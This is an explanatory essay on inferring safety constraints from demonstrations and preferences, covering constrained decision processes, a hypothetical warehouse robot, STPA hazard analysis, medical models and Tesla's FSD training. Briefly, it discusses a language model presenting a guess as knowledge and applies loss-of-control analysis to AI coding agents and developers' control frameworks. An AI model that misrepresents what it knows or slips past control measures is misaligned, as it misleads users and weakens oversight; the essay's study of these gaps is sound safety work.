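# What safety constraints learned from data leave out

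## What it means to learn a safety constraint from data

A safety constraint is a limit on what a machine may do while it carries out its task, such as a rule that a delivery robot must keep clear of people or that a car must stay under the speed limit. Engineers usually write these limits by hand, but in a line of research that took shape in the late 2010s, an algorithm infers them from data. The data are either demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person or an expert program doing the task acceptably, or people's judgements about which of several behaviours they prefer. Work on robotics and automated driving has relied mostly on demonstrations, while work on language models has relied more on preferences.

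### States, actions, reward and cost

Researchers in this field describe a machine as making a series of decisions. At each step it is in some *state*, which includes everything about the situation that bears on the choice, such as the machine's position, speed and load. It then takes an *action*, which leads to a new state. The *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The *reward* is a number that measures success at the task, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

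Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car and road, the law may limit speed to 100 km/h and the engine may limit acceleration to 4 m/s². Both limits fit their definition of a constraint as a set of state-action pairs that must not occur. Recordings of that car contain no speeds or accelerations above these limits, but we can't tell from the recordings alone which limit is a legal rule and which is due to the engine.

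To build limits into the problem, researchers attach a second number to each step, a *cost*, and cap it. The result is a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways of writing the cap, including one where the limit changes from moment to moment, as a speed limit does along a road. Among the most popular is this one:

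$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost. The factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. The goal is to maximize average reward while keeping average cost at or below the limit $\epsilon$.

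Because the limit applies to an average, this is a *soft* constraint. Suppose a collision costs 1, everything else costs nothing, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. Leaving the discount aside, a policy that has one collision in every hundred runs is within the limit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point: a soft constraint permits visits to states far more costly than $\epsilon$, so long as they are rare enough. A *hard* constraint has to hold at every step of every run. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write it as

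$$\Pr_{\pi}\big[\,c(s_t,a_t)\le 0\,\big]=1 \quad \text{for every } t$$

and one collision in a million runs is enough to break it. If costs can never be negative, setting $\epsilon$ to zero turns the soft version into the hard one, since an average of non-negative numbers is zero only when all of them are.

Whether a constraint should be hard or soft depends on what a violation does. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions or voltage limits in a power grid, and soft ones where the system can recover or the limit only expresses a preference. Hard constraints require an accurate model of the system and some tolerance for excess caution. According to *Safe Score Matching* (2026), most methods that learn safe behaviour by live trial and error solve the soft version,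 which limits violations on average. This is convenient because a program can subtract a penalty proportional to the violations from the reward and train on the result. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, object that a car has to avoid collisions absolutely, which is different from penalising them. They have a point, but data seldom shows which kind of constraint applies. Fifty recorded runs without a collision fit a limit of one collision per thousand runs almost as well as they fit a total ban.

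The same scheme applies to language models. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next stretch of text, the reward is helpfulness, and the cost is harm.

### Why anyone would infer a constraint

A constraint $c$ only needs to be learned when nobody can write it down, which is often the case. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking a friend to make toast. The friend will avoid breaking the plates without being told, but a household robot lacks that background knowledge. Its owner could set a limit on the torque in its joints, but "don't break things" is hard to express mathematically and, worse, easy to forget, because a human helper would never need to be told.

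Other limits shift with the circumstances. Liu and colleagues give the example of the gap between cars merging on a motorway. A small gap is fine in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but it must be much larger in bad weather with fast cars and an emptier road. Any fixed minimum will be wrong in some conditions, and few drivers could state exactly how the gap they leave depends on weather, speed and traffic.

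Driving law is hard to encode by hand, even though legislators have already written it down. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) had to split four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions and match them to a catalogue of traffic situations with 227 entries. Whether a left turn is legal can depend on the signals, the road markings and the right of way all at once. Speed limits differ between cities, and amendments take effect on particular dates. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, calls encoding the full code of even one jurisdiction "daunting". As of October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still give the difficulty of engineering constraints by hand as their reason for learning them, with driving and warehouse work as examples.

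An essay in Communications of the ACM raises a good objection to learning constraints from data. It accepts that learning from examples is the right approach to knowledge people can't put into words, such as how to recognise a face. But it calls relearning knowledge that people have already made explicit "quixotic", like joining a company and insisting on working out the standard procedures by watching colleagues. It also argues that this makes systems less safe, because people cannot easily inspect or contest a rule that exists only inside a trained model. Jian and colleagues offer some support by listing recent incidents in which automated cars broke the written rules, including a Waymo taxi that reportedly stopped illegally and got in the way of emergency crews. They mainly blame the way most such systems learn to drive implicitly from data. A list of incidents can't establish that cause,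 since a car with hand-written rules can also misread a junction. Still, it would be strange to infer a speed limit from traffic when there is a sign by the road. The case for inference is much stronger for the plates and the merging gap.

### How it differs from copying, and from inferring a reward

*Constraint inference*, also called inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, means working out from demonstrations, given the reward, which constraints the demonstrator obeyed. The evidence is what the demonstrator could have done but didn't. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a simple example in which a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. People must have been avoiding the carpet on purpose, so the robot should avoid it too. Chou and colleagues built a method on the same idea that searches, for each demonstration,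 for ways of doing the same task with higher reward. If the demonstrator was competent, each of these must violate a constraint.

That reasoning requires knowing what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises existing work for assuming that the algorithm is given the complete reward function in advance and that all the demonstrators are of one type.

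The obvious alternative to learning a rule is behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to output whatever action the demonstrator took in each state. Liu and colleagues explain that a small error takes the machine slightly off the recorded paths, where its predictions are worse, so the errors accumulate. A cloned program also transfers badly to places where actions have different effects. And a robot that has cloned someone's way of making toast has no separate rule about plates that it could apply when washing up.

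Another alternative is to infer a reward that penalizes whatever the demonstrator avoided. A robot trained this way can reproduce the demonstrations perfectly and still do what the demonstrator avoided when conditions change. In an example from Liu and colleagues (with one number filled in), the shorter of two routes passes through a certain spot and earns 10, while the longer route avoids the spot and earns 9. The demonstrators always take the longer route. One algorithm infers that the spot is off limits, and another infers a penalty of 1.5 for passing through it, which lowers the shorter route's reward to 8.5. Both now behave exactly like the demonstrators. If conditions change so that the longer route earns only 8, the robot with the constraint still takes it, but the robot with the penalty goes through the spot because the shorter route is still worth 8.5.

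A constraint against entering a spot applies however long the detour around it. This is a strong argument for constraints if the spot is a pedestrian crossing, but a constraint that was wrong from the start also stays in force.

### A warehouse, and the ways a learned rule can go wrong

A hypothetical robot carries boxes from a loading dock to the packing tables and earns more reward the sooner they arrive. The shortest route crosses a patch of wet floor next to a washing bay, where a yellow warning sign stands. Two dry aisles of equal length go around it. A much longer route goes out through a fire exit and back in across the yard, but nobody has reason to use it. For some weeks, skilled operators steer the robot by remote control while a computer records every run. They always take the same dry aisle.

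The managers want the robot to stay off wet floors and keep clear of the fire exit. These are *intended safety requirements*, the things that the people responsible for the system would, on reflection, want it always or never to do, whether or not anyone has written them down. An algorithm then derives a *learned constraint* from the recordings.

An *omission* is an intended safety requirement that the learned constraint lacks. The likely omission here is the requirement about the fire exit. The operators avoided both the fire exit and the wet floor. The reward explains why they avoided the fire exit, since that route is slow, but not why they avoided the wet floor, which would have been quicker to cross. Operators who cared about the fire exit would therefore leave the same recordings as operators who never thought about it. Kim and colleagues note more generally that when two constraints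 differ only in states the demonstrator never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them.

A *distortion* is a learned constraint that tracks something correlated with the requirement instead of the requirement itself. Every run that avoided the wet floor also avoided the yellow sign, so the algorithm may learn to avoid the sign instead of the water. The robot will then drive through an unmarked spill and avoid a dry floor where a cleaner left the sign. Jian and colleagues found a similar error when they used a language model to match traffic provisions to situations. Without special training, the model found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it assigned were correct. It often assigned the label "intersection" to provisions that merely mentioned traffic lights, probably because the two often occur together.

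An *over-restriction* is a learned constraint that forbids safe behaviour. For example, the second dry aisle is as good as the first, but the operators ignore it out of habit. An algorithm built on the assumption that people use equally good routes equally often will wrongly infer that the unused aisle is forbidden. Kim and colleagues found that earlier methods often learned to forbid "*all untaken* rather than just *unsafe* behavior".

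A learned constraint that forbids too much can make a robot less safe as well as slower. Suppose a pallet blocks the robot's usual aisle. The constraint correctly rules out the wet floor, but it also wrongly rules out the second aisle. The robot goes to the fire exit instead, because the constraint doesn't rule it out.

### How much of safety shows in behaviour

How closely do learned constraints match what people mean by safe behaviour, and where does a requirement get lost between stating it and testing the finished system? People have opposite expectations about this.

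One idea behind learning safety constraints from data is that the behaviour of experts contains more safety knowledge than any rulebook. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL, argues similarly that work goes right because people adjust what they do to the conditions, not because they do as they are told. It adds that safety managers nevertheless study the one event in 10,000 that fails and pay little attention to the other 9,999. If so, recordings of ordinary good work hold knowledge that no manual contains. But the argument is about people in organisations, and it leaves open whether an algorithm could extract that knowledge from a recording.

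The other expectation is that behaviour shows only the part of safety that happened to be tested, so 9,999 uneventful runs would show only what people do when nothing goes wrong.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, found support for both in small simulated rooms. Their robot had instructions to reach a door but none about vases, and it saw the room only as a person, Alice, had left it. In one room, a vase stood in the middle, where Alice could easily have knocked it over. The algorithm inferred that the vase was likely to be intact only if Alice minded breaking it, so the robot went around it. In another room, the vase stood far from any sensible route for Alice. The intact vase was therefore no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it on the way to the door. This failure arose when the algorithm was given Alice's starting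 point. When it was given a range of possible starting points instead, it considered pasts in which the vase was at risk.

Under two cruder methods, which penalise the robot for making changes or closing off options, the robot left the distant vase intact. It also let the battery run out in a toy train that Alice wanted to keep running, because both methods counted replacing the battery as a side effect.

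## Stating what safe behaviour is supposed to include

Shah and colleagues could call the broken vase a failure because they had decided in advance that Alice wanted it whole. A warehouse has no such standard unless its managers write one. Neither the recordings of the operators nor the constraint an algorithm learns from them includes anything about the fire exit, so an engineer who compares the two will find no discrepancy. The omission shows up only when someone compares the constraint with a list of what the managers wanted.

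Engineers turn to learning when nobody can write a constraint down, but people can still state what safe behaviour should include, because a rule for judging a machine can be far vaguer than a rule for running one. "Don't break the plates" won't steer a robot's arm, but anyone can use it to tell whether the robot did well. Some rules are also much easier to say than to show. Innes and Ramamoorthy, in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of telling a robot to limit its hand's speed near fragile objects, which takes one sentence to say but may take a large number of demonstrations to show.

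It also matters that managers write the list before the operators start recording. Managers who write it after seeing what the robot has learned will be tempted to leave out whatever it didn't learn, and the operators will already have finished recording.

### The semantic gap

Safety engineers called this problem the *semantic gap* before anyone applied the term to learned constraints. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the gap between the functions people intend a system to have and the functions its specification contains. Intentions are implicit and ambiguous, and they cover more than any explicit document does. The gap has three causes. Surroundings such as a city street are too varied and changeable to describe in full. The system itself is complex and may change as it learns. The machine also takes over decisions that people used to make. A specification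 for an ordinary car can leave a great deal out because the driver will fill it in. For example, a driver who finds an obstacle in the lane might cross a solid line to get round it, though the law forbids this. An automated car that sticks to the rule could surprise the driver behind and get hit.

Burton and colleagues argue that learning behaviour from data only moves the problem. Engineers no longer have to derive a full specification, but they now have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent. This is hard when a trained model can assign a pedestrian a probability of 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, with no difference that a person could see. It also requires the engineers to state the intent first.

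Their medical example is AI Clinician, an advisory system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 variables to sort each patient into one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The method ignores the patient's history. Doctors tend to keep a treatment fairly steady from hour to hour, which may be a good thing, but a system that uses only the present state can't learn to do so. Some fluid losses also never enter the electronic record, so the system may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. The developers had to leave something out to make the task manageable, and both problems come from omissions that mattered rather than from a malfunction.

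The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults and assumes that a car working as intended is safe, an assumption the newer one drops. The newer standard defines an *insufficiency of specification* as a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some triggering condition occurs. One example is a cruise control whose incomplete specification of following distance lets the car get too close to the one in front. Another is an uncommon road sign missing from the specification. A car might drive for years before it meets that sign, and until then the omission won't show in its behaviour.

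Manufacturers following the standard look for such insufficiencies and their triggers, change or restrict the function where necessary, and keep monitoring cars on the road. The vocabulary is a little unfortunate, because ISO defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", and Burton and colleagues want to keep the two separate. ISO does add that the specified behaviour might not match what the driver expects. As of July 2026, a revision of the standard was at the working-draft stage.

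### From a feared outcome to a requirement

Asking people to list everything a robot should never do works poorly, because the most obvious requirements are the easiest to forget. Hazard analysis instead starts with what people are afraid of losing. One widely used method is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in the *STPA Handbook*. A *loss* is an outcome that the people responsible won't accept, and a *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a requirement. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the requirement is that they keep a minimum distance.

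In the warehouse, one possible loss is people dying because they can't escape a fire. The matching hazard is the robot blocking the fire exit, so the requirement is that the robot must keep the exit clear. The analyst found this requirement without observing a fire, even though weeks of recordings had left it out.

The handbook adds a second kind of requirement for when the hazard occurs anyway. If aircraft get too close, someone or something must detect this and act to prevent a collision. If the robot breaks down in the doorway, it must raise an alarm, and perhaps a person must be able to push it aside. If the robot never breaks down while the operators are recording, they cannot demonstrate either response.

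The analyst then models who or what controls the system and asks how each command could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when it's needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. With the command to stop, for example, the robot could fail to stop for a person, stop in the fire exit, stop too late, or start moving again before the person is clear. Stopping in the fire exit is easy to overlook because stopping is usually safe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) has a template for turning each of the four ways into a requirement, such as "Controller X shall provide CMD Y within F seconds of G".

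Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but that claim covers only the categories. The analyst still has to think of the situations in which a command might be unsafe, such as the one involving the fire exit.

### Why a cost on states is sometimes not enough

Requirements written in plain English have to be turned into numbers before they can be used to train a robot, usually as a cost on individual states and actions. This works very well for a forbidden patch of floor but badly for other requirements, such as the one Innes and Ramamoorthy added to a demonstration of pouring, that the robot must not tip the cup until it is close to the bowl.

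Suppose the state records whether the cup is at the counter or over the bowl, and whether it is upright or tipped. The cup starts full at the counter, and the robot can move it, tip it or straighten it. The obvious cost is 1 for tipping the cup anywhere except over the bowl and 0 for everything else, with a limit of zero. This prevents the early spill. But after pouring, the robot might take the empty cup back to the counter and turn it upside down to drain. The rule allows this because the cup has already been to the bowl, but the cost forbids it.

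Choosing cleverer numbers won't help. Compare two runs:

- **Run A:** move to the bowl, tip, straighten, move back, tip, straighten.
- **Run B:** tip, straighten, move to the bowl, tip, straighten, move back.

Run A obeys the rule and run B spills the drink on the counter, but both contain the same six combinations of state and action in a different order. Their total costs are equal whatever cost we assign to each combination, so any limit on the total allows both runs or neither. Discounting later steps doesn't solve this, because a robot that waited a while before spilling would get the same discount.

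The solution is to add one bit of memory, $m$, which starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the cup first reaches the bowl:

$$m_0=0,\qquad m_{t+1}=\max\big(m_t,\ \text{over}(s_{t+1})\big)$$

$$c(s_t,m_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_t=0 \text{ and } a_t \text{ is "tip"}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\text{over}(s)$ is 1 if the cup is over the bowl in state $s$ and 0 if it isn't. In run A the memory is already 1 at the first tip, so the total cost is 0. In run B the first action has a cost of 1. A limit of zero now allows A and forbids B.

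Engineers can write such rules more compactly in *linear temporal logic*, which adds the time words "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The cup rule becomes "not tipped *until* over the bowl". Unlike the cost above, the standard "until" also requires the cup to get there eventually. In a thesis, Abdulkhaleq developed an algorithm that translates the unsafe software scenarios found by STPA into this logic, so that engineers can check software against them.

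The rule still lets a robot carry the full cup over the bowl, bring it back without pouring, and empty it on the floor at no cost. People presumably meant "don't spill the drink". If the state recorded how much liquid was in the cup, a cost on tipping a cup with liquid in it anywhere but over the bowl would capture this without any memory of earlier states. But Innes and Ramamoorthy's robot took in only the positions of its gripper and the objects around it. So whether a cost on single states is enough depends on what the engineers put in the state, and they can get the logic right but still formalise the wrong sentence.

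### Seven kinds of requirement

The table sorts requirements by form. "Ordinary demonstrations" means recordings of competent people doing the job on normal days.

| Requirement, with an example | Can a cost on single states and actions express it? | What else does it need? | Would ordinary demonstrations reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state: stay off wet floors | Yes | Nothing, if the state records where the water is | Only where breaking the rule would have paid |
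| Cumulative budget: use at most 3 units of energy | Yes as an average over runs, no as a cap on every run | A running total | Partly, if demonstrators come close to the limit |
| Order in time: no tipping until over the bowl | No, unless the state happens to record the relevant history | Memory or temporal logic | Partly; the order is visible but might be habit |
| Rare catastrophe: no fatal collisions | It can cap how often a named disaster happens, but not how bad the worst runs are | A limit on tail risk | Hardly ever |
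| Duty to act: brake for a person, stop to help | Yes if the duty is immediate, by putting a cost on inaction | A timer for deadlines, temporal logic for "eventually" | Only if the emergency happens during recording |
| Exception: cross the solid line only to pass an obstacle | Yes, if the state records what the exception depends on | A fuller state, or a ranking of rules | Partly; exceptions can look like violations |
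| Reasons and honesty: say the gas is off only if you have checked | No, if the state holds only outward behaviour | Evidence of what the speaker knew | No |

The energy budget comes from *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022). As a soft constraint, it limits average use across runs, so a robot can use 5 units on one run if it uses 1 on the next. That is fine if the aim is to limit an electricity bill. But if the battery holds only 3 units, the robot's state needs to include a running total of the energy used, with a hard constraint that keeps the total from exceeding 3.

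A cap on average damage is more dangerous when harms differ in size. Suppose one policy does 1 unit of damage on every run, while another does 1,000 units on one run in a thousand and none on the rest. Both average 1 unit per run, so any cap on the average allows both or neither. A limit on *tail risk* applies only to the worst outcomes, for instance by capping the average damage over the worst 1% of runs. That average is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second. An outright ban on catastrophes is usually unworkable where chance plays a part, because the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero, as Gaurav and colleagues point out.

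Exceptions to a rule cause trouble because recordings can leave out the reason for them. If a recording includes the position of the car but not the lorry parked in front of it, a careful driver who crosses a solid line to get round the lorry looks like someone who doesn't care about solid lines. An algorithm might then infer that there is no rule about them.

Honesty is the hardest case. A technician who tells a customer that the gas is off may have checked the valve or may have guessed. If the gas is off, a recording of the conversation would be the same either way. A cost function can penalise a language model for false statements that somebody is able to check, but not for a lucky guess presented as knowledge. To detect such a guess, we'd need to look inside the model, or change the evidence it was given and see whether its answer changes.

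As the right-hand column shows, demonstrations provide little of the information needed, and some methods discard part of it. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) extract a set of rules from demonstrations, train a simulated robot under them, and then delete the rules that the robot rarely or never broke during training. They reason that such rules cover places with little reward, so the expert is less likely to have been following them. This makes the remaining rules easier to read, and it's a sensible guess about the expert. But it would also delete any rule about the fire exit, because a robot trained to finish quickly seldom goes that way.

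### The objection that no list is complete

A critic could object that all this assumes a complete list of requirements, which nobody can write. If the world is too varied for a full specification, as Burton and colleagues argue, it is also too varied for a full list of requirements, and the people who forgot the plates when writing rules may forget them again when listing hazards. There is also no single correct list. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to the use of AI coding agents inside the companies that build them. They say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly identify different sets of hazards.

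I think the critic is right about completeness, but the comparison doesn't need it.

The managers can show that a learned constraint lacks the rule about the fire exit as long as that rule is on their list, even if they forgot others. But a partial list can never prove that the constraint includes every rule it should. Both points also hold when engineers later use the list as a test.

In an analysis they call exploratory, Carlucci and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of AI developers, along with some regulation, against a model of what a working system of control requires. They found about 50 points where the published account was incomplete or inconsistent. In that account, for instance, someone has the authority to expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody has the authority to cut it back. The companies may well have such a person, but the analysts could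 spot this gap in the published account without knowing every hazard, because they knew that a power to expand use needs a matching power to reduce it.

Starting from losses also makes people less likely to leave something out. Few people would think to write "don't stack the plates on the edge of the counter", but most owners would quickly think of "the robot breaks our things". Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, partly because gaps are harder to spot in a long list. A list that short won't mention the plates, but it gives the owner a reason to ask about them.

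## Choosing and checking the demonstrations

Once the warehouse managers have a list of requirements, they can check the recordings against it before any algorithm learns from them. Problems are easiest to fix at this point. If no recording shows a blocked aisle, the operators can record one. After training, people will discover the gap only if the robot does something wrong and somebody notices.

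Recordings of competent, uneventful work can misrepresent safety in several ways. Recording more of the same work fixes only the simplest of these problems, which is that something rare never happened during the recording.

### Situations nobody recorded

Suppose a person steps out in front of the robot on one run in 10,000. The chance that $n$ recorded runs contain no such case is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}\approx e^{-n/10{,}000}$$

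For 1,000 runs, that chance is about 90%. The operators would need about 30,000 runs to reduce it to 5%, and even then they would expect only about three examples to learn from. These figures also assume that the recordings are representative of everyday work, but operators who know they are being recorded may wait for a quiet hour.

An algorithm that treats places missing from the demonstrations as forbidden will produce over-restrictions, and one that treats them as allowed will produce omissions. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it reasonable to infer that a place is unsafe if no expert visited it. That works in their simulated environments because they put the forbidden zones there themselves and checked that a robot would gain by entering them. In a warehouse, a place may be unvisited only because nobody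 had a delivery there that month.

A company with a large fleet can search its data for rare events, but somebody has to know which events to look for. Tesla's *Article 39*, a 2026 filing for European approval of its driver-assistance system, describes training on "critical situations that most drivers may never encounter in their lifetime". Reuters (2026) interviewed nine of Tesla's former data labelers, the workers who review and annotate its video. Four former employees said that managers often started new projects after news reports or social media posts showed the system making mistakes. One project dealt with railway crossings, an obvious hazard for a car, after reports that cars had failed to stop at them.

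### Hazards that somebody else kept away

In a well-known medical example from the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts that one method produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. This worked so well that those patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

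Suppose that with ordinary care, 20 in 100 asthmatics die, compared with 11 in 100 other patients. The asthmatics get intensive care instead, which cuts their deaths to 5 in 100. A model trained on the records of these patients correctly predicts that asthmatics die less often than the others. But if a hospital uses that prediction to send asthmatics home, they lose the intensive care that kept their death rate low, and at least 20 in 100 die.

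More records would only make the 5 and the 11 more precise. Recording the treatment as well would reveal the problem, but might not solve it. If every asthmatic went to intensive care, no record would show what happens to one who didn't, and the hospital would have to ask someone who knows about asthma. The researchers decided not to use the project's most accurate model, a neural network, on patients. They could find and remove a bad rule in a readable model, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the network had picked up.

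The warehouse might have a forklift driver who always waits for the robot to pass. The recordings would then show the robot crossing a junction at full speed hundreds of times without incident. If they don't include the forklift, they don't show that this was safe because the driver waited, and it stops being safe when a less patient driver takes over.

### Demonstrators who break the rules

People often break safety rules because it saves time and usually does no harm. This is a problem for constraint inference, which treats the reward that demonstrators passed up as evidence of a constraint. A driver who speeds hasn't passed up the time saved, so their driving gives no evidence of a speed limit. The strictest version of the method assumes that every demonstrator obeyed the constraint, so a single recorded violation rules out the true one.

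Liu and colleagues tested how much violations matter. One of their environments contains a simulated running robot called the Half-Cheetah. It earns reward for distance and can run backwards more easily than forwards, but the constraint forbids it to go back beyond a certain line. They trained an expert program under this constraint, recorded its runs, and gave four algorithms the recordings but not the constraint. Each algorithm inferred a constraint and trained a new policy under it. The *violation rate* is the share of runs in which that policy crosses the line.

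Liu and colleagues normally leave out any expert run that violates the constraint. With only violation-free runs to learn from, two of the algorithms produced policies that never violated the constraint in 100 test runs, while the other two had violation rates of 40% and 47%. The researchers then made the expert take random actions during recording, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its runs contained a violation. As this share rose, the trained policies violated the constraint significantly more often and earned less reward before doing so.

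An algorithm's score on clean demonstrations is a poor guide to how well it will perform when some demonstrations contain violations. The two algorithms whose performance fell most had scored 0% and 47% on clean data. The most robust had scored 40%, and even its performance fell sharply when 80% of the runs contained violations.

The experiment may understate the problem with human demonstrators, because its violations came from random actions. Drivers break rules on purpose to save time, often in the same way and at the same places. An algorithm may be able to average out random blunders, but a shortcut that everyone takes is hard to distinguish from good driving.

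### Filters that keep only what went smoothly

The obvious remedy is to throw out the bad runs. Liu and colleagues could do this because they had written the constraint and could check every run against it. They avoided using recordings of real people as expert demonstrations because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey. Someone sorting such recordings may have to go by outcomes instead and keep the runs that ended without a crash, a hard stop or a complaint.

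Filtering demonstrations by outcome removes few rule violations, because most violations cause no harm. Suppose one in 10,000 rolled stops leads to a collision, compared with one in 100,000 full stops. Removing every collision leaves 99.99% of the rolled stops and 99.999% of the full stops. If 90% of drivers in the data rolled through before filtering, about 90% of those who remain did too, even though rolling through is ten times as likely to lead to a collision.

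The same filter can remove most of the emergencies in the recordings. When an operator brakes hard because a colleague steps out from behind a shelf, that run is one of the most useful demonstrations in the collection, but a filter for smooth driving deletes it. It would be better to judge whether the operator acted well given what they knew at the time, which means keeping some rough runs and discarding some smooth ones.

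### Skills and senses the machine lacks

A demonstration that was safe for the person who gave it can be unsafe for a machine that copies it. A driver doing 25 metres per second (90 km/h) might follow 20 metres behind another car because she can see through its windows to the brake lights further ahead. If this lets her react half a second sooner than a machine that sees only the nearest car, the machine needs another 12.5 metres to be equally safe, but the recording contains only the 20-metre gap.

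A distortion can also be unavoidable if the robot can't sense something the demonstrators can. The warehouse operators may spot the wet floor by its shine, but a robot whose sensors don't detect water can rely only on the yellow sign.

Tesla's system relies on cameras. According to Reuters, as of May 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was investigating at least nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which the system failed in poor visibility such as fog or sun glare. A person facing the same glare can lower the visor or shade their eyes, so a mismatch between human and machine senses could partly explain the failures. Nobody has shown that the training data played any role.

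### Tesla and the stop sign

Several of these problems occur together in the system Tesla sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Version 11 included over 300,000 lines of hand-written code, and version 12 replaced almost all of it with neural networks that learned from video of people driving. This training is closer to copying than to constraint inference, so FSD has no separate learned constraint that anyone could read. Any limits it learned from people are mixed in with the rest of its driving, so the choice of recordings matters even more.

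Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, showed version 12 in a live broadcast from Palo Alto in August 2023. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the stop sign because regulators insisted on it. Later, Musk had to intervene when the car almost ran a red light.

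This is the best evidence in the Tesla case that a violation came from the training data, because Tesla's own people made the connection. If the car had learned to stop from human driving, nobody would have needed to train it specially. This still doesn't prove that the data caused the violation at that particular stop, since a car can also misjudge where the line is. The 0.5% also depends on how strictly Tesla defined a stop, such as whether a car creeping along at walking pace counted.

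If the 0.5% figure is right, a million recordings of cars at stop signs contain about 5,000 full stops. A company with Tesla's fleet could discard the other 995,000 and still have enough data. But it could identify the full stops to keep only because the rule is written in law and a reviewer can check whether a driver followed it. For an unwritten requirement, such as leaving a nervous cyclist more room, nobody could say which recordings to keep.

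The regulators wanted the car to stop, so rolling through didn't match the intended requirement, whatever its merits. If nearly everyone rolls through, the law may be too strict for an empty crossing with clear views. But a full stop also gives the driver time to notice somebody they hadn't expected, and recordings where nobody was there don't show this benefit.

### How Tesla chose its clips

Tesla selected which of its customers' driving to train on. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk about the early work on the neural network, which had analysed 10 million frames of video by early 2023. When asked in effect whether the system would only be as good as an average driver, a Tesla engineer named Shroff said no, because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human labelers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what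 "a five-star Uber driver would do".

This is better than a filter on outcomes, since people judge the driving itself, but they judge it by a passenger's standard. Passengers give five stars for a smooth and prompt ride, and few would take one away because the driver rolled through an empty junction or kept up with traffic doing 10 km/h over the limit. A clip could therefore meet Musk's standard even if the driver in it broke the law. The standard also leaves out the views of pedestrians, who don't rate the driver.

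Former workers have made more serious allegations. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* summarises a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former employees who labelled video for Autopilot, Tesla's more basic assistance system. Tesla allegedly told some of them to ignore signs that banned U-turns or right turns on red. One former worker thought the aim was to make the car drive like a human rather than "a robot that's just following the rules". If this is true, Tesla knowingly put violations into the training data. But these are workers' recollections, which don't establish that any car made an illegal turn as a result.

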